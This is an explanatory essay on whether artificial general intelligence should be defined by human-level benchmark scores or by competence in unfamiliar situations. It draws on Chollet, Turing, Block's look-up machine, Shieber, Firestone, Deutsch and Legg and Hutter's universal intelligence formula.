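# Should benchmark scores or competence in unfamiliar situations define artificial general intelligence?

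## Two meanings of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad ability, as opposed to a program that does a single job. People usually define the standard relative to humans, but they disagree about how a system must meet it. Some researchers count a system as AGI when it reaches human level across a broad set of tests. Others require flexible competence, meaning that the system does well at tasks that neither it nor its makers prepared for.

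People can therefore disagree about whether the same machines are AGI. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called Astra and said that AGI might have arrived or be close. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) collected reactions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, thinks current models still fall short because they needed so much preparation to achieve that breadth. In his view, a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet first.

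### Benchmarks, memory and generalisation

Much of the evidence on either side comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Careful benchmark makers keep the answers from anyone who builds AI systems. A developer runs a system on the tasks, and a grader, often another program, marks the output and gives it a score, such as the percentage correct. A leaderboard ranks the systems by score. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, since every team faces the same test, anyone can repeat it and further runs are inexpensive. He also notes that the winning models on Kaggle, a site that hosts such contests, are often too specialised to the contest to be used on the real problem behind it.

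A high score means little if the system has only remembered the answers. A noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every possible position in advance plays perfectly but does not generalise at all. Generalisation means doing well on cases that differ from the ones the system learned from. For example, a program trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs generalises if it can also sort new photographs.

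Chollet separates cases that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developer. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Evans knew what such puzzles looked like, worked out how to solve them and wrote the method into the code, so in Chollet's view the developer solved the test.

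Novelty also comes in degrees. An unseen photograph of a cat is only slightly novel. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed for robots, is a harder case because nobody can list beforehand what the robot will find. Flexible competence begins at about this level of novelty. The most novel tasks share only abstract features with anything met before.

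A score can also overstate a model's ability because of contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the model's training data. OpenAI's model o3 solved more than a quarter of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had access to the test data while it was building o3, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025). This access does not prove that any questions reached the training data, but outsiders cannot tell from the score whether any did.

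The other is the harness, the software around a model that controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication will get it right every time if the harness gives it a calculator. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, argue for testing the whole system, tools included, but they concede that this is odd, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Scores on the same set of questions can differ by 37 percentage points depending on the interface, according to an article on Astra at the Chinese site Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

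### Where the name came from

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They had to be able to replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or built like a brain.

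Hardly anyone noticed this earlier use of the name, and it was later invented again. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the research institute MIRI, Goertzel recalled that he thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence".

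In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for not using the existing term "strong AI". It unfairly made existing programs, such as the chess machine Deep Blue, sound weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "Artificial general intelligence" also recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admits that "general" is a problem, because no real system will ever be totally general.

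The editors wanted a word for breadth, to set their subject apart from single-task programs, but their book's definition also required an ability to learn. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, an AGI solves varied problems in varied contexts and can learn to deal with problems it did not know about when it was made. That definition contains both of today's goals, and Gubrud's earlier one leaned towards replacing workers, so appealing to the original meaning will not settle how to define AGI.

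### The two goals at their strongest

A defender of human-level test performance can treat exam scores as evidence of intelligence without equating the two. We credit other people with general ability because of what we see them do, and tests can give us the same kind of evidence about machines if they are broad and honest enough. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. They take ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, from a long-established psychological theory of human intelligence and describe tasks that test each one. They usually treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they recommend rephrased or similar questions to guard against contamination. Burnell and colleagues, at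 Google DeepMind, list ten abilities of their own. They ask for private questions, independent auditors, tasks in many formats, and a comparison group of ordinary adults who sit the same tests under the same conditions.

A system that met such a standard would have no large gaps for critics to point to, and the test results would show where other systems were weak. These lists also cover more than stored knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues include solving novel problems on the spot and retaining new information from recent experience, and Burnell and colleagues make learning one of their ten faculties. A goal defined by tests can therefore include a good deal of flexible competence, if there are tests that measure it.

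The case for flexible competence starts from that last condition. Once somebody has written a test, developers can prepare for it. Chollet argues that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, they can reach any level of skill at a known task, and that a longer list of known tasks only means they need more of either. Skill at a known task is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program can play well without that ability because its programmers built in the skill, so its strength is evidence of their intelligence.

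On this view, a general system should perform well in situations it wasn't prepared for. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and found that many stress learning and adaptation. That emphasis makes sense only if people meet situations that nobody could have foreseen. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's definition of AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's.

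This division is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". In 1968, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described the field as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence in humans. Chollet contrasts this with a paraphrase of another founder, John McCarthy, according to which machines should do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

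### What the dispute is about

Everyone cited here judges a system by what it does. Chollet published his own benchmark, a set of visual puzzles, and Marcus wants a single system to succeed at three or more of five set tasks, one of which is Wozniak's coffee test. The disagreements are over which tasks count, how much preparation to discount, and whether it matters how the system reached its answer.

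The definitions hardly overlap in their choice of tasks. OpenAI's Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, refers to "most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude specialised commercial know-how and anything physical, and remark that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value in real life, whether for social, economic or artistic reasons. Legg and Hutter do not restrict tasks to human concerns. Chollet keeps to tasks within human experience but requires that they be unfamiliar.

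Preparation is harder to deal with. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster and the adult can do more, so the answer depends on how long they can work on a problem before being judged. If a system must respond immediately, the test mostly measures experience. If it has unlimited time, it can succeed by blind trial and error. Legg and Hutter call most intelligence tests static because they use one-off problems and do not measure learning. A gifted person with little schooling can do badly on them. Psychologists have long distinguished fluid ability, which is solving new problems on the spot, from crystallised ability, which is using knowledge already learned. A language model trained on much of the internet is an extreme case of crystallised ability.

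People who simply want the work done can often ignore this objection, as Chollet acknowledges. He calls a score on a task a "perfectly appropriate" measure of success if and only if handling that task, as first specified, is all one wants from the system. The objection matters when the task may change, or when the system must deal with things its creator did not plan for.

Researchers who rely on tests disagree about whether it matters how a system reaches its answers. Morris and colleagues make it a principle to look at capabilities rather than mechanisms, and Burnell and colleagues also focus on what a system accomplishes, leaving open how it does so. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of AGI definitions, notes that Morris and colleagues still leave room for definitions based on internal processes if research into how models work makes them practical. Hendrycks and colleagues do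 care how a system gets its results. They object to "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a missing ability. A model with no lasting memory can seem to have one if its user gives it the entire record of a project each time, and a search tool can make up for unreliable recall. They expect people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

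A definition matters to research because it determines what researchers measure and try to improve. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence in general, as did Chollet, and others have since applied their definitions to AGI.

| Source | Definition in brief | What a researcher who adopts it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Success at reaching goals across as many different environments as possible |
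| Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Skill gained on unfamiliar tasks, relative to prior knowledge and experience |
| OpenAI's Charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | How much paid work the system does better than people, with little supervision |
| Morris and colleagues | Levels of performance and of generality | How the system compares with people, and on how wide a range of tasks |
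| Hendrycks and colleagues | Versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Results on human-style tests of ten mental abilities |

Some of these rows overlap. Morris and colleagues count learning new skills among the tasks of a general system, as *Defining AI Agents* points out, so their scheme falls partly under each meaning. Legg, who suggested the name, is an author of the first and fourth definitions and of Burnell and colleagues' framework.

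The choice of definition still affects which failures a researcher takes seriously. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) makes this point about research definitions in general. For example, a model might pass every law examination but, after a month in an office, have retained nothing about how the office works. Hendrycks and colleagues would count this as a failing grade in one of ten abilities, while Chollet would consider it a central failure. An employer guided by OpenAI's Charter would want to know how much of the work requires remembering what happened the week before.

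### What evidence can settle

Evidence can show whether the two goals differ in practice. If every system that improves on broad tests improves equally on tasks it was not prepared for, the choice between the goals is mostly about terminology, and researchers may as well use whichever test is cheaper. If some systems improve on one but not the other, the choice has consequences. Evidence can also show whether each goal can be measured. Broad tests can be contaminated, and a task is no longer unfamiliar once developers have seen it. Finally, the field's history can show what researchers build and what they neglect when they adopt each goal.

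Experiments cannot settle which goal people should choose. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveys several definitions before settling on a working one, AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even on projects that last for months. This definition suits discussions of jobs and dangerous capabilities, but it would be a poor fit for a psychologist who wanted to know whether machines learn as people do. A company that needs invoices processed in a format that never changes has little use for flexible competence, but the maker of a household robot can hardly do without it.

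## Philosophical arguments about judging by performance

In part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes asked how people could tell a machine that looked and acted like a human being from a real human being. He allowed that machines might do many things as well as people or better, as a clock keeps time more accurately than a person can. But he thought that they would fail at other things, and that these failures would show that they acted from the arrangement of their parts and not from knowledge. He called reason a "universal instrument" that can be used on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action. He concluded that, in practice, no machine could hold enough arrangements to act in all the circumstances of life as reason lets us act.

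Descartes's other sign was language. He thought an engineer might build a machine that cries out when touched in a certain place, but he did not believe it could reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can.

Descartes thought of reason as a faculty of the soul and took wide-ranging performance as evidence of it, not as its definition. His argument relies on a guess that a machine would need too many separate parts to perform so widely. The mathematician Alan Turing gave a reason to doubt this guess. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) explained that one digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, provided that somebody gives it the right program. The computer therefore doesn't need a new part for each new action.

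### Turing's open-ended test

Turing proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. The game has no fixed list of questions. Turing liked the question-and-answer format because it could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his sample questions include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet.

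The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions. In one of Turing's examples, a machine has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing points out that oral examiners already use this method to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

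The Turing test is much closer to a test of flexible competence than most benchmarks are, since neither the machine nor its maker knows what the interrogator will ask. But it covers only what people can do by typing, so it would not show whether a robot could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

Turing treated success in the imitation game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, because a machine might think so differently from us that it failed. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. People often mistake this prediction for the test's pass mark.

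Human judges are a weak point of conversational tests. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Longer and more suspicious questioning would expose a program like this one, so the example shows only that a short test with trusting judges is poor evidence of intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block raised an objection that applies even if the judges never make a mistake.

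### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against a definition suggested by Turing's test, that conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He assumed for the sake of argument that someone could define "sensible" exactly, then described a machine that has this capacity.

1. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
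2. A very large and clever team could in principle list all the conversations in which one party's remarks make sense throughout. To give that party a definite personality, they might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line.
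4. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one and prints the line that follows. It goes on in this way until the hour is up.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, so by the definition it is intelligent. But it only searches a list, and Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies as well as on its capacity to produce sensible ones. The team could handle a longer test just by writing a longer list. Block extends the argument to a robot's whole behaviour, arguing that an intelligent being could have senses that deliver only a finite number of different signals in a given time.

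Block thinks a machine programmed by people could still be intelligent. If it had general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours belongs to us even though our parents helped to form it. But when the look-up machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. This resembles Chollet's complaint that the developer of ANALOGY solved the test, but Block's argument does not depend on who did the work. He thinks an identical machine that came about by cosmic accident would be just as stupid, because its processing is so elementary. He also does not require a machine to work as we do, and thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but their minds worked differently.

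The list would be absurdly long. Block takes an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them also make sense. If an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The programmers can economise by storing a single reply to each thing that the interrogator might say at each point. But every further question still multiplies the number of replies by 10¹⁵:

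| Questions the interrogator may ask | Replies the machine must store, roughly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10³⁰ |
| 8 | 10¹²⁰ |
| 50 (an hour) | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

Block does not think the size matters. The definition is supposed to tell us what intelligence is, so one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. If somebody's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

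### What a pass can prove

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that such a machine is conceivable. But in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he asks what we could conclude about a machine that could actually exist if it passed the test, and he answers in two stages.

The first stage is about sampling. Suppose someone throws darts at random at a partly red board, and three-quarters land on red. With four darts this might be luck, but with hundreds it is very unlikely that red covers less than half the board. Shieber applies the same reasoning to a machine that replies sensibly in at least 75 per cent of *k* randomly chosen conversations. He calculates that a machine able to handle less than half of all possible conversations would do this well with a probability below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand.

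The second stage is about storage. Shieber puts a generous upper limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits, or yes-or-no units of information, on what the universe could hold. English carries about five bits per word, so there are about 10²⁰⁰ different conversations of around 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak. A complete table for longer conversations would not fit in the universe. More recent physics lowers the limit to about 10¹²⁰ bits, which the machine would reach at the eighth question on Block's figures. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a table for conversations of under five minutes would exceed that limit.

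Passing a serious Turing test is therefore very strong evidence that a machine is not looking up its answers. Shieber adds that he has answered only Block's argument, and that another argument against the test might succeed. *Behaviorism and psychologism* challenges Block more directly, arguing that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

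Block's argument still refutes any definition of AGI that mentions only success on a test of limited length. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding a requirement that the system avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that Dennett had conceded his point, since this is a condition on how the system works. Chollet's definition also depends on more than the system's answers, because it takes account of prior knowledge and experience.

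Shieber's reply holds as a claim about evidence only if the interrogator can ask anything. For a benchmark of 500 fixed questions, a look-up machine needs only 500 stored answers, which would fit on any phone, and someone could build it if the questions have leaked. Shieber also describes the "cooked demo", in which a questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well. The transcript looks impressive, but an outsider can learn nothing from it about the program's general ability. Real judges do not choose at random from all possible conversations either, so their verdicts are good evidence only about the kinds of conversation they tend to start.

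There are also many possible systems between a complete table and a mind. Block imagined a hybrid with a fairly small store of conversations and a set of tricks like Weizenbaum's. No law of physics rules out such a system, and it might do as well as most people. A language model is far too small to be a complete table, so it must work out most of its replies somehow, but we can't infer from this how far its ability extends beyond what its makers prepared it for.

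It is also unclear how much further an argument from inner workings can go. Block also suggested that a robot would arguably not be intelligent if it worked out its responses from a description of a person's psychological processes. According to Shieber, Block later said this claim went too far. It is much harder to deny that a machine is intelligent when its processing is as rich as a brain's than when it searches a list.

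### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. (In the phrase "flexible competence", the word means being able to do well.) A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because of limited working memory. Someone who speaks only English, by contrast, fails to understand Mandarin because they lack the knowledge.

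Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that anyone who compares people with machines should distinguish performance from competence, as psychologists do with infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But in experiments, they stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one that rests on a surface. They know that unsupported things should fall, and they may drop toys only because they can't yet control their hands. Sometimes a fairer test confirms the original failure. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps they just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

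Firestone finds that unfair tests can explain some, but not all, of the apparent failures of image-recognition programs. Some programs confidently labelled meaningless patterns as a crossword puzzle or an armadillo, but they had to pick from a fixed set of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same choice, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the programs' vision is not entirely unlike ours. In other experiments, nine networks did little or no better than guessing at judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Firestone found nothing unfair in the test that would explain this gap. The networks were an early type, so the result does not show what later systems can do.

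Success can also mislead. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that identified skin cancers in photographs partly by checking for a ruler, which was less likely to appear beside a harmless growth. Experimenters can often expose such shortcuts by altering the test.

These arguments concern evidence for AGI more than its definition. They can also be abused, since a system's defenders can blame every failure on the test conditions and its critics can attribute every success to a shortcut. Firestone's cases suggest that anyone who offers such an explanation should change the relevant condition and run the test again.

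People will still disagree about which limitations are superficial. A linguist studying grammar can ignore a speaker's poor memory, but an employer can't ignore that a model forgets each day's work.

### The argument from breadth

Chen, Belkin and colleagues put much more trust in performance in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. They answer yes and say the evidence is clear. They interpret Turing's question as being about "flexible, general cognitive competence", so they do not simply equate AGI with high scores. They assume that humans have general intelligence and ask whether we now have similar grounds for attributing it to machines.

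Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* summarises the evidence from Chen and colleagues. In March 2025, judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. Readers preferred some literary texts by language models to those by human experts, and models had achieved high-level results in mathematics, science and coding. Chen and colleagues conclude, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that "by reasonable standards" we have generally intelligent machines, once we make fair comparisons and avoid a bias towards humans. They also criticise sceptics who always predict failure just beyond what current systems can do and revise the prediction whenever a system succeeds.

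The breadth of this evidence counts for more than any single item. A trick might explain success in one field, but a separate trick for each of many fields is less plausible. This is close to Descartes' reasoning, except that it now favours the machines. But Descartes assumed that nobody could equip a machine for so many different occasions. A company that trains a model on much of the internet is attempting preparation on that scale, so breadth is weaker evidence of flexible competence in a model than in a person.

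Critics replied within weeks. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that benchmarks measure specific capabilities under controlled conditions, so success on them does not entail general intelligence. That is true, but inferring an ability from behaviour does not require entailment, and we do not have it for other people either. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), a letter to *Nature*, raises the worry that behavioural tests may reward pattern matching in place of real cognition. Block made the same objection, but with a clear example that the letter lacks. To make the objection persuasive, critics would have to say which processes count as mere matching and predict where a system that relies on them will fail. Critics who won't do this are open to the complaint about sceptics who keep retreating.

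In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, published in April, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci objects that the comparison with people is lopsided, because not knowing in detail how human thought works does not make us ignorant about systems we built. The human mind is a natural phenomenon from which we get the concept of intelligence, whereas engineers designed language models to predict text. If Block is right, a system's workings can count against it. But "predicting text" describes the task the model was trained to do, not the processes it uses to do it. Block's Martian example is a reason not to treat a difference in workings as a lack of intelligence.

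In a March 2025 survey, 76 per cent of leading researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. Because this was a forecast about a method, we can't infer from it what the respondents would have accepted as AGI.

### Deutsch and the creation of explanations

The physicist David Deutsch (2019) holds that AGI researchers should instead look for the ability to create explanatory knowledge, and he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that have this ability. In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, he argued that nobody can specify it the way programmers specify other features of a program. A programmer can specify a temperature converter by stating the right output for every input, but nobody can list the acceptable new explanations of dark matter beforehand, because an explanation on the list would not be new.

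In the same *Aeon Magazine* essay, Deutsch therefore finds it ironic that computer science still tries to build human-like thought "on essentially behaviourist lines" when psychology has largely given up behaviourism. He did not regard better performance at particular tasks as progress towards AGI. In a 2012 article for the Oxford Martin School, he wrote that no one was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been, although by then there were many game-playing programs, search engines and chatbots.

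Of all these arguments, Deutsch's is the most plainly about what AGI is, but it still leaves room for behaviour as evidence. Nobody can list new explanations in advance, but people can criticise and test one after it appears, as scientists do with each other's theories. If a system regularly produced explanations that survived such testing, on problems its makers had not solved, we would have good reason to think it could create new explanations. Most people never add a theory to science, so if they are to qualify, an explanation must count as new when it is new to the person who works it out, even if others already knew it.

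Deutsch has since added a condition for general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks that we recognise people as general intelligences by telling their story, and that thinking is primarily about choosing one's motivations. He was responding to a test that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed for a future model. Choosing one's motivations requires more than the ability to explain, since a system might explain whatever people asked it to without choosing a problem for itself.

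Deutsch's standard, like flexible competence, requires something developers cannot supply in advance, in this case a new explanation. But a system could be flexibly competent without meeting his standard. For example, a robot might learn by trial and error to make coffee in any kitchen without being able to explain why one of the machines leaks.

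## Mathematical definitions of general intelligence

Anyone who writes a formula for general intelligence has to decide exactly which tasks count and how to treat a system's preparation, while a definition in words can leave both vague. Legg and Hutter made these decisions for their own definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

One mathematical definition starts with an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, somebody tosses two coins repeatedly and a player guesses how many heads will come up. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head. If they are biased, an attentive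 player will notice after a while and change the guess.

### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter call their measure universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which fixes how likely each observation and reward is at every point.
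- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to describe it than to write it out. The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity.

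The environments in E can't all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected answer to "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58, but nobody thinks 58 is the intelligent answer.

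To illustrate the sum, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and that the last one is chess. (A real description of chess would be much longer.) The weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A chess machine that earns the full reward of 1 at chess and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A crude learner that earns 0.5 and 0.4 in the two simpler environments and nothing at chess scores 0.075. Legg and Hutter likewise rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. They note that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened.

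Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and confirming that length would require ruling out every shorter program. Some programs run forever, and there is no general method for identifying them all. Hutter's AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is incomputable for the same reason.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence cannot be computed, but they do not regard this as a fault. They compare it with randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. If we defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Defining AGI as a set of benchmark scores has the same weakness.

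Universal intelligence has something in common with both sides of the dispute over AGI. It is a performance score, and Legg and Hutter describe their approach as "unabashedly functional". They say they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic look-up table like Block's, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. They also deduct nothing for built-in knowledge. But the agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in, and it has to collect reward while it finds out, so slow learning lowers its score.

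In practice, then, a high score would require much flexible competence, unless someone had prepared the agent for the most heavily weighted environments. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less and less. They show that an agent can be prepared to come as close as we like to AIXI's score by memorising what AIXI would do for enough opening steps. Like Block's machine, this agent would need an impossibly large table, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

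### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and count program lengths on that machine. Suppose the invented case used a different reference machine, one with a built-in command for chess. The program for chess might then take 2 bits, and those for the other two environments 4 and 6. The chess machine's score would rise to 0.25 and the learner's would fall to about 0.04, which reverses their order even though neither has changed.

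Any reference machine can run another's programs if it first loads a translator, so changing machines can add at most the translator's length to any complexity. This constant hardly matters for many purposes, but complexity is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so a translator of only 20 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could alter the ranking of agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

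Eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike proved that the choice can change the ranking completely. The main construction in their paper goes roughly like this:

1. Pick any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing.
2. Describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this rule, but gives it no reward ever again once it breaks the rule.
3. Pick a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it carries most of the weight.

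On such a machine, doing nothing earns almost the highest possible score. The machine also affects AIXI, which uses the same weights as its initial beliefs about the world. An AIXI built on this machine gives so much weight to the threatened penalty for breaking the rule that it keeps obeying as long as it expects some reward, so it never discovers that the penalty doesn't exist. If the rule is a bad one, this AIXI's score on an ordinary reference machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

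They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but they had no satisfactory account of a natural one. An earlier attempt to find a favoured set of machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, failed because the required average does not exist. We could require every machine to have a short translator to and from one we trust, but we would then have to decide which machine to trust. The proof shows that rankings can go badly wrong, but it does not show that they do on the machines a researcher would be likely to pick.

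Choosing a reference machine, like choosing questions for a benchmark, amounts to choosing which tasks matter. Occam's razor does not remove this choice, and some people doubt that the razor belongs in the definition at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of it. The mathematics does not guarantee that short programs can describe the environments people care about, such as a hospital ward or a stranger's kitchen.

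### Chollet's formula

Chollet thinks we should choose a scope of tasks and then measure how efficiently a system acquires skill at them, rather than use a single scale for all conceivable environments. For human-like intelligence, the scope would be tasks within human experience.

He measures efficiency mainly because unlimited data or built-in knowledge can produce skill. He describes a program that stores situations from a video game together with the right move in each. In a new situation, it makes the move stored for the most similar one. If the developer can run the game as often as they like, they can store a close match for almost every situation, and the program will play very well. But it will be no better than before at handling a situation unlike any it has stored.

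OpenAI trained its system Five on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top players. According to Chollet, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. It also played with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Knowledge can produce skill, just as data can, and it did so in Evans's program ANALOGY. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs to take IQ tests, and that the programs scored about as well as people.

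Chollet grades systems by how far they can go beyond their preparation:

| Grade | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No generalisation | Only cases with nothing uncertain about them | A noughts-and-crosses program that has checked every position |
| Local generalisation, or robustness | New cases of a known task, after many similar ones | Sorting new photographs of cats and dogs |
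| Broad generalisation, or flexibility | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee | A household robot that works in any kitchen |
| Extreme generalisation | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | A human being |

He mentions universality, the ability to handle any task that anyone could tackle in our universe, as a possible further grade, but does not think it a reasonable goal. In 2019 he thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation, though this judgement is not part of the definition.

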